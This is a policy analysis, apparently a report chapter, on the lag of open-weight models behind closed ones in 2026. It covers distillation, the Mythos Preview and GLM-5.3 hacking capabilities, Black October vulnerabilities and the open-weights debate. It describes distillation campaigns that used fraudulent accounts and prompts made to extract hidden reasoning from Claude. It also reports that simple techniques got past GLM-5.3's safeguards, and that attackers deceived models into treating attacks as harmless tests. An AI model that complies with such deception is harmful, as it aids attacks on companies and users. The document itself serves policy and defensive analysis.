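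Stealing weights would be the fastest channel, because the thief wouldn't need to train anything. In March 2023 somebody leaked Meta's first Llama model about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. But nobody has publicly shown that a rival stole the weights of a leading closed model, and theft isn't needed to explain R1, since other labs have had good results with its training method.

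### Cheaper training and better software

Newspapers reported that R1 had cost about $300,000, which is accurate only for the step from V3 to R1. Guo and colleagues counted 147,000 hours of chip time for that step at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, or $294,000. Scientific American puts the cost of the base model, V3, at about $6 million more. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments.

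The low cost still matters for diffusion, because any company with a good base model could afford to try adding reasoning, which cost about 5% as much as the base model had. DeepSeek used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which American export rules had barred from sale to China since 2023. Dozens of companies could have paid for that, though a student could not.

A model can also become more useful after release without any change to its weights. When Guo and colleagues sampled many answers from R1-Zero and took the most common one, its AIME score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. Programmers can improve results further by giving a model tools, letting it work for longer, or writing software that splits a task into steps. A developer's pre-release tests may therefore underestimate what people will do with the same model a year later.

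### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek used it to give a mid-sized model, with 32 billion parameters, much of the benefit of R1's training without repeating that training. Reinforcement learning alone brought the base model to 47.0% on the AIME. Training the same base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help, brought it to 72.6%.

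Hiding a model's chain of thought leaves outsiders with the answer and little of the reasoning, which makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it. In November 2024 an academic team in Shanghai reported that a model trained on only tens of thousands of solutions distilled from o1 had beaten o1-preview on the AIME.

DeepSeek told the reviewers of its paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by those models. Sun found the denial as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, couldn't be certain, but thought other labs' replications showed that DeepSeek's method probably worked well enough without such help.

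American companies made broader accusations in February 2026. Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic thinks it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for use in reinforcement learning |
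| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which partly gets around developers' efforts to hide a model's reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits.

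None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations. Others questioned how much the conduct differed from standard industry practice, and Fortune (2026) discussed where improper copying begins. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and widely used when a company applies it to its own models. Critics could also point out that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. That is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't affect how much the Chinese companies gained.

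A later accusation is harder to assess. In September 2026, three American security agencies said that Moonshot had used data extracted from Claude Fable 5 to train its open-weight model Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, described the claim as "asserted, and unshown". Independent testers had scored K3 by 17 July, 38 days after Fable 5 came out, so any data from Fable 5 must have entered K3's training late. This may be possible, since MiniMax reportedly changed its target within a day.

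### Would the lag grow if distillation stopped?

In June 2026 Sayash Kapoor argued that restrictions would gain a few months at most, even if the United States closed off its models. The leading American companies already hid their models' reasoning, and Anthropic already refused Chinese customers, yet the lag had not grown. Chinese companies had made real engineering improvements, and cutting them off might push them to make more. He compared the leaders' results to the first four-minute mile, because once one developer shows that something is possible, others know where to direct their effort. He also thought no secret was left to protect, since even job advertisements from the leading companies and their suppliers show what they are working on next.

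Anthropic argues that the same catch-up does not show that export controls have failed. It says that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, and that extraction on this scale needs advanced chips. If so, export controls limit both the training of new models and the copying of existing ones. Anthropic sells competing models and has long supported export controls, so it has an interest in this reading. It did not estimate how much longer the lag would be without this extraction.

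Kapoor's point about existing defences is his weakest. If thousands of fraudulent accounts got past them, the steady lag shows that weak defences made little difference, but not what better ones would do. The replications of R1 are stronger evidence for him, because they suggest that published methods, a good base model and a moderate number of chips were enough for that advance.

That may not hold for the models of 2026. Anthropic says the three campaigns concentrated on long programming tasks and tool use. A program often can't check those results as easily as a maths answer, so a stronger model's examples and grades are more useful there. Even the campaign attributed to DeepSeek, under 1% of the total, could have helped, given that the Shanghai team needed only tens of thousands of solutions.

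Unlike the other channels, distillation also requires access to the model. A follower can learn from an announcement or a paper about a model that nobody can use, but it can distill only one it can query. A developer that restricts a new model to a few trusted customers therefore prevents most distillation while the restriction lasts, whatever it announces, but it also denies the model to everyone else.

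### Three ways to count the lag

Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones by an average of four months in general capability, measured by a single score that combines results from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This comparison is lenient because it counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated rescorings. If the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

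Mozilla used a different metric, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The research organisation METR measures this in hours of skilled human work. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open models are 4.4 months behind. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but the estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

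Individual releases vary much more than these averages. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well as each open model and the day that open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
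| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag also grows between open releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. An average lag taken just after a major open release will look shorter than one taken just before it.

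The choice of test affects the measured lag even more. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind on Raschka's index, but on WeirdML it was the first open model to match GPT-4, which had come out 16 months earlier. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about 7 months for working out from photographs how furniture fits together, close to its figure for hacking.

A short lag in time can still leave a considerable gap in performance. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time scored 60 on the same index, against 51 for GLM-5.2, a difference that someone choosing between the two would have noticed.

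### Why the true lag may be longer

All these comparisons measure the lag from the date a closed model became available or its score became public. Companies often finish a model months earlier, and sometimes never release it. The lag between when a company first develops a capability and when an open model has it is therefore longer, by an amount outsiders can't measure.

Training models to do well on benchmarks also makes open models look closer to the best closed models than they are. Developers can train on public test questions or very similar ones, and Epoch AI thinks open-model developers do this more aggressively than closed-model developers. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but roughly 8 to 10 months on private ones. Some of that difference may come from hosting companies running open models badly. If the difference is mostly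 real, an attacker with an open model would be less capable than public test scores indicate.

Most people also can't run the best open models on their own equipment, though governments and large companies can. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Criminals can still rent the hardware or pay a company that hosts the model, but then the provider has a record of the payment and can cut them off.

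### Whether the lag is shrinking

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that open models are matching breakthroughs by closed models faster than before. They divide recent history into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), and find that in each period open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model of that kind. But closed developers have usually improved on that first model by the time an open one matches it, so open models can catch up with each breakthrough faster and still be as far behind the current best.

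Open models' lag behind the current best has no clear downward trend. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, slightly shorter than its figure for 2026. The 17-benchmark comparison found that the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. Mozilla, however, estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates held, open models would catch up in about a year. That seems unlikely if open developers learn what to build from closed models. One or two new models can also change such fitted trends a lot.

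Most of this evidence fits a lag of around four months on public tests, with wide variation from one release to the next. The gap in capability can change even if the lag stays constant. If closed models double the length of task they can handle every 5.5 months, a four-month lead lets them handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(4/5.5) ≈ 1.7), or about ten hours of work when an open model can handle six. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lead would let them handle tasks about 2.5 times as long.

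Even so, as Kapoor points out, many of the dangers depend on what an open model can do, however far ahead the best closed model is. Faster progress brings each dangerous level of capability sooner, and defenders have the same four months to prepare for a bigger jump. In the invented example used earlier, defenders fix 20% of the remaining weaknesses each month, so a four-month head start reduces 100 weaknesses to about 41. If each new generation of models exposed 200 weaknesses instead, about 82 would be left when attackers caught up, unless defenders could also use the better models to fix them faster.

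## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: a restricted hacking capability becomes public

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release. To give defenders a head start like the one in the earlier calculation, it let selected organisations use the model to repair important software. Less than five months later Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which did almost as well in some of the same tests. Security companies, governments and reporters have recorded much of what defenders and attackers did before and after that release.

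### Restricted in April, public in August

To do harm with a flaw in a program, somebody has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to steal data or take over a computer. Modern software has several layers of protection, so an exploit often has to combine several flaws, and until recently only skilled people could do this. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that Mythos Preview could build a whole exploit of this kind, and that this was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it. The jump in ability that the British government's testers noticed was clearest in multi-stage simulated attacks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

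Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and started Project Glasswing the same day. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the project as an effort to use the model to secure the world's most critical software. Anthropic chose the participants. According to Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI have given early access to trusted partners such as large companies and government agencies.

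People outside the programme reportedly used Mythos Preview without permission. If so, defenders were not its only users. But Anthropic still held the weights and could cut off an intruder's access.

In June the American government blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5, a successor to Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. The controls were brief, but they gave foreign companies a reason to prefer a model that nobody could take away from them.

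Chinese developers already offered such models, which were getting better at hacking. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. AISI had reached the same conclusion for short tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did even better in CAISI's tests.

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai considered the model so capable that it withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. A few security partners could use the model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone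 use and modify them. Two weeks from the announcement was 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Two weeks may be enough to test safeguards but is much too short to repair many flaws. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. In Reuters, Baptista and Chen describe the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted access, because Z.ai argued that open-source programmers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. The company claimed its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source projects for more.

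### How close GLM-5.3 came

A month after the weights came out, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported Anthropic's own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. One test asked the models to write exploits for Google's Chrome browser, and a harder one required them to take full control of a program's execution. The table below shows the scores, as given in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, with results from other testers.

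Barry's estimate for Epoch AI is less favourable to GLM-5.3, and so are the results from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports Irregular's results and CAISI's estimate of the lag.

| Tester | What the tester measured | Result for GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
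| Anthropic | Working Chrome exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Anthropic | Full control of a program | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| CAISI | Lag in hacking ability | About 4 months | Leading American models |
| Epoch AI | Lag in hacking ability | 6 to 7 months | Closed models |
| Irregular | Simulated attacks with many stages | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a similar test |

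In the Chrome test, a difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be due to chance. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, two other well-known open models, scored 0% on the harder test. On that test, at least, the skill went from absent in open models to nearly level with Mythos Preview in a single release, rather than improving gradually over several.

Anthropic also found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in most attempts but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. This difference matters less than it may seem, because anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards altogether.

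CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag roughly agrees with Anthropic's results, because four months before the end of August was the end of April, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Four months is also the average lag that Epoch AI found for general capability. But a lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared, and would mean that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up.

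### Why the estimates differ

The kind of work each tester set is probably part of the explanation. Writing an exploit is a difficult but fairly compact problem that a model can practise many times. Irregular's scenarios were much longer. GLM-5.3 had to choose a route through a simulated network, coordinate steps that depended on one another, and recover when something failed (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). It completed three of these scenarios at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

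Closed models have done much better on such tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 9 out of 10, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports a separate result of 12 out of 12, although the sets of scenarios were not identical. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. AISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, whose lag was longer on whole-network attacks than on short tasks. So GLM-5.3 was probably close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits but further behind at carrying out an attack from start to finish.

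Memorization also affects the scores. Irregular put flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which can reveal the flaw if the model remembers the code from before the flaw was added. This would not help with a flaw that has been in a program from the beginning, because no clean version exists. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it may not change the ranking much, but it is a reason to doubt that a model with a high score will find as many unknown flaws in practice.

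The length of the delay also depends on the starting date, as it did for reasoning models. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, so counting only models that the public could use gives a later start and a delay of fewer than 143 days.

Anthropic had an interest in its result because it sells closed models, was preparing to offer shares to the public, and had been calling for regulation. Z.ai, which also had an interest in high scores, announced that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Since both companies gain if GLM-5.3 looks formidable, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between rivals usually is.

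Government testers provide some independent support. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### What defenders did with 143 days

Anthropic reports that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A discovery protects users only after somebody confirms that the flaw is real, writes and publishes a fix, and the users install it. Some flaws will be dropped or delayed at each step. Nobody knows how many serious flaws the software contained in total, so the 10,000 could be most of them or a small fraction.

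Researchers would also have made some of the discoveries without Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that they could already find many of the same bugs by other means, often more cheaply. Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools, claimed to have beaten Mythos in several tests. If that is right, Glasswing added less to defence than its total suggests, and attackers depended less on such a model than Anthropic feared.

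Software makers published many more fixes in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* reports that Microsoft issued its largest update ever, covering more than 1,400 flaws, many apparently found with Claude. According to an Epoch AI count described in Mother Jones, some of the biggest technology companies and open-source projects now typically report 600 critical flaws a month, up from perhaps a couple of dozen a few years ago.

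But the head start was too short to fix PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the websites whose language outsiders can identify. People had raised the possibility of this kind of attack as early as 2004, and in 2024 researchers identified some of the underlying problems but judged them too complex to exploit. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* describes how the security firm Calif built working exploits in early August, using both OpenAI's models and human expertise. OpenAI and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, later found the flaws independently.

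PHP's maintainers published a fix on 21 October, about eleven weeks after Calif's work and nearly eight weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. The fix did not at first cover older versions of PHP. Sundararajan's *Black October* describes how volunteers did much of the repair work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the process had been too slow and manual to cope with the number of flaws he expected in the coming months. Finding flaws had once been the slow part. AI had made it much faster, but repairs still depended on a small number of tired people.

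Glasswing's focus on widely used software made sense, because one fix in a browser or an operating system can protect millions of people, including those at hospitals without access to Mythos Preview. But many open-source maintainers and small security firms had to do without the model, as did people defending a network during an attack, who can't wait for a software maker to release a fix. Hugging Face, for example, had to use GLM-5.2 instead.

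### The patch gap

Publishing a fix reveals the flaw to attackers, who can compare the new version of the program with the old one and work out what was wrong. They can then attack anyone who has not yet installed the update. The time between a fix's publication and its installation is called the patch gap. It creates an information hazard that defenders can't avoid, because they can't send a fix to every user without also sending it to attackers.

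The gap used to be less dangerous because few people had the skill to turn a fix into an exploit. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) warned in April that models like Mythos would make this work faster, and that attacks on known but unrepaired flaws would probably increase.

Epoch AI later tested how well GLM-5.3 could exploit six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes one result, a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who merely visited it. A skilled person might charge far more than $1,000 for such work and would be harder to find. But Lambert notes that an attacker still has to set up the website and get people to visit it. Firefox also normally updates itself, so attackers have less time to use an exploit than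 they would with software that people update by hand.

Wiz saw the number of internet-connected machines with the PHP flaws fall by about 67% in the first week after the fix, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*. If the number fell by the same proportion each day, roughly 85% of those machines were still vulnerable after one day and 11% after two weeks. An attacker who needed only a day to write an exploit would therefore find nearly eight times as many targets as one who needed two weeks.

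The real decline was probably fastest at the start and then slowed. Nearly half of the affected organisations still had not finished after a week, even though PHP's flaws were in the news and governments were telling people to act. Most flaws get far less attention. The makers of Plex, a program for storing and streaming films at home, published a fix for four flaws in early August, but many people still had not installed it when attacks began in mid-October.

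Organisations also struggle to find every copy of a faulty program. PHP runs inside some firewalls, for example, and few owners think of a firewall as containing a programming language. A week after the fix, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the PHP flaws. It had confirmed 218 as vulnerable and 144 as fixed, and was still investigating 354. Even Alpine Linux, a project with expert staff, installed the wrong version of one update for GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. Its next update also left the flaw open, because the fix worked only in GitLab's official packages.

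An attack on PHP has to suit the way each server uses its memory, whereas an attack on a browser needs less tailoring because millions of people run identical copies. Hacktron, a security firm, tested whether AI models could adapt the PHP exploit to new targets. Leading closed models did so in hours, but the open models it tested failed. Hacktron expects this gap to narrow.

The patch gap also makes a head start shorter than it looks. Updates published in May reached users while few attackers had a model that could quickly exploit the flaws they fixed, but by October anyone could download GLM-5.3. If defenders find a flaw during the head start but publish the fix afterwards, their users benefit much less.

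### An embargo that failed

PHP's maintainers knew about this problem, so on 20 October they announced an important update for the following afternoon but did not describe the flaws. They wanted to prepare users without helping attackers, but the plan failed at several points.

Attackers may already have known about the PHP flaws. Amazon keeps decoy computers on the internet to record attacks, and one of them recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the details became public. Nobody has explained how the attacker got them.

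A hint was also enough for others to find the flaws. Dan Lorenc, whose company later helped test the fixes, had heard only that something was coming in PHP. That night his team found the same problem using a leading model and a simple request, according to Mowshowitz in *The Hackening*. Lorenc's team had its own software around the model, and Ryan Austin of Calif warned that no model finds every bug with simple prompts. Even so, the episode is a clear example of an idea hazard, because before AI, someone who heard that PHP had a serious flaw might have searched for months to find it.

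On the day of the release, the details leaked more than six hours early. Lorenc decided to send out repaired versions before the agreed time and apologised to the maintainers for the stress this caused them.

Some defences did not require users to install anything. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began filtering out known attacks on PHP for its customers, including those who pay nothing, about nine hours before the announcement. Such filters give users more time to install a fix, but they can miss a new form of the attack and don't protect websites that use another provider.

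### Flaws, attacks and damage in Black October

The PHP problem was one of five serious ones that became public between 16 and 23 October, and security workers started calling the month "Black October". The name covers very different events. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that a newly disclosed flaw hasn't necessarily been used by anyone. The table separates disclosure from use, based on Hacktron's account from early November.

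| Problem | Fix | Attempted attacks | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in PHP | 21 October | Widespread, the first on 17 October | Attackers took over 24 firewalls and a management server |
| Four flaws in Plex | Early August | From 17 October | Attackers installed unwanted software, on an unknown number of servers |
| Flaw in Brotli, which unpacks compressed data | 21 October | Yes | Few public details |
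| New flaw in GitLab | 21 October | None reported | None reported |
| Weak keys at eMudhra, which vouches for websites' identities | Blocked on 17 October | None reported | None reported |

Attempted attacks on PHP far outnumbered known successes. Cloudflare's chief executive said his company saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes and millions soon afterwards. Most of these probably came from automated programs trying the same attack on every website they could reach. On 24 October the PHP Foundation said it had not seen a successful attack. Two days later the security company Dream Research reported the 24 compromised firewalls, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

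Some of the disruption came from defensive measures. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution while it installed updates. Taking them offline was harmful, though much less so than losing control of them.

Attackers also used AI directly that month. Reuters reported that one criminal had set AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and Microsoft described another who used an AI tool to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. In a third case, hackers automated much of their work against 400 financial institutions in Latin America. They used models from Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's company SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, and got past some safeguards by convincing the models that the work was part of a harmless test.

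Open models therefore account for only part of what happened, perhaps a small part. Researchers found the PHP flaws with closed models and reported them to the maintainers for repair. The Latin American attackers used both open and closed models, and may have reached Moonshot's model through a hosted service instead of running the weights themselves. Dream Research found signs that the attackers who took over the firewalls had used AI tools, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. None of these reports links any damage to GLM-5.3.

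That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because investigators will usually find it easier to show that an attacker used a hosted model, whose developer keeps records. On the other hand, people are quick to suspect AI when something breaks. There was much speculation that AI had played a part in an October attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, but no public confirmation. Researchers at the security company Claroty then showed that AI could help write exploits for the same systems in 28 minutes for about $6, but this doesn't establish whether AI was used in the October attack.

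### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

In April, several people had warned of terrible consequences if Mythos Preview escaped. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile governments got the model. Anthropic wrote more cautiously that the effects of such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Mowshowitz predicted chaos and expected attackers to have a supply of unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software.

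Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, argued in early autumn that these warnings were wrong. GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet little seemed to have changed. He concluded that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought a leak would have led to more security incidents, but that these would have been an acceleration of existing trends.

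Black October followed, and on 30 October Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a period in which the whole software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable expense. He gave more credit to people who had described the danger as a new era of instability, and counted Mowshowitz's warning among the more reasonable ones. He still thought that people would muddle through, and that the strain on emergency security teams was a sign that the system was working.

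Lambert was right that the strongest warnings have not come true for GLM-5.3. By early November the confirmed damage was serious for some victims, but hospitals and power grids had not failed across whole countries. His view also gets some support from PHP, which left most of the web with exploitable flaws for nearly eight weeks after GLM-5.3 came out. The first known attempt to use them came on 17 October. Criminals may be slower and less capable than people feared, or open models may just not have been good enough yet to exploit PHP, as Hacktron's tests suggest.

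However, his conclusion about April does not follow. Between April and the actual release in August, defenders found more than 10,000 flaws. If their repairs helped, September would have been quiet even if an April release would have been a disaster. OpenAI's report that nobody had seriously misused GPT-2 had the same weakness.

A month is also a short time to judge by. Criminals have to hear about a model, learn to use it and find a way to make money from it. The PHP Foundation's statement that it had seen no successful attacks was out of date within two days. New incidents can be hard to interpret. On 29 October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals because hackers were suspected of stealing billions. Lambert mentioned the case but thought cryptocurrency companies had already suffered too many thefts to be a good indicator.

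The warnings are also difficult to test, because a claim that the effects "could be severe" is hard to prove wrong. If defenders had prepared and nothing had gone wrong, Anthropic could have credited Glasswing, and if things had gone badly, it could have said that the danger was real. Events could disprove only the bolder warnings, although Lambert thought that the leading critics of open models had in effect made a testable prediction.

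How long the turbulence lasts depends on how many old flaws remain. OpenAI expects the number of discoveries to rise sharply in the coming months. Jake Williams, a security consultant, agrees that more long-standing bugs will surface but thinks the supply of easy ones is limited. If he is right, a head start prevents harm permanently, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that defenders have repaired everywhere. But defenders will need another head start every time if each new model finds a new set of flaws that earlier models missed.

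Researchers cannot observe what would have happened in 2026 if Mythos Preview had been an open model. They could, however, count successful attacks after August on programs that Glasswing's participants examined and on similar programs that they did not. They could also compare flaws whose fixes came out before GLM-5.3 with those whose fixes came out afterwards. A large difference would suggest that the head start worked. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose critical software, which attackers have more reason to target and which usually has more people to maintain it. Anthropic and its partners would also need to publish which programs they examined and when each fix came out, and any list of programs that they left out would interest attackers.

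## The 2026 dispute over open weights and gradual release

In July 2026, officials in Washington were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot had just unveiled Kimi K3, which it said rivalled the best American models. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the launch unsettled investors and prompted talk of a crackdown. A week later, on 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it to oppose a possible ban.

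The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also asked officials not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft. They admitted that a developer loses control of a model's weights after releasing them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers would use advanced AI anyway, so defenders needed models of comparable ability. They said relying on a few closed models is also risky, because attackers can breach them and outsiders may not notice when the models fail.

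Meta and Palantir signed the letter early, and Google and OpenAI joined that weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organisations as signatories. Many had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and the food delivery company DoorDash, another signatory, uses Kimi for some internal tasks. Google and OpenAI had less obvious reasons to sign, since they mainly sell access to closed models. None of the signatories promised in the letter to publish a frontier model of its own.

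### Why Anthropic did not sign

Anthropic was the only leading American AI developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever having called for a ban. He described open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good" and agreed with the signatories that they widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He also thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because terrorists and criminals "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

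He disagreed with the signatories about security. He saw no reason to assume that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defenders would need years to respond even if everything went well.

Amodei proposed three measures instead:

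- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter large-scale distillation of American models.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory testing for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

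Anthropic has also proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees air safety, to screen advanced models.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), thought this position defensible, but noted that a rich company can more easily afford testing than a small open-source team. It supported exempting smaller developers, as long as AI companies don't set the threshold alone. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, pointed out that Anthropic supports open models that aren't dangerous, but that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If the industry is right, mandatory testing could effectively ban the best open models. Amodei set no pass mark, so it is hard to say how many models would fail. He hoped that new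 training methods might make open models safer.

Amodei conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would need to take part. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, since China would also suffer in a pandemic.

### American policy by December 2026

The government already had a testing scheme, but it apparently left out open-weight models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order did not authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline. OpenAI then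 limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request until officials approved a wider launch.

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law authorising it, and that a president could use secret rules to favour friendly companies. Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the rules were still unpublished on 13 October.

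People who had seen the scheme told reporters that it covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Officials might review an open model later if it represented a breakthrough. Tech Policy Press attributes the exclusion of open models partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a lobby group for smaller technology companies.

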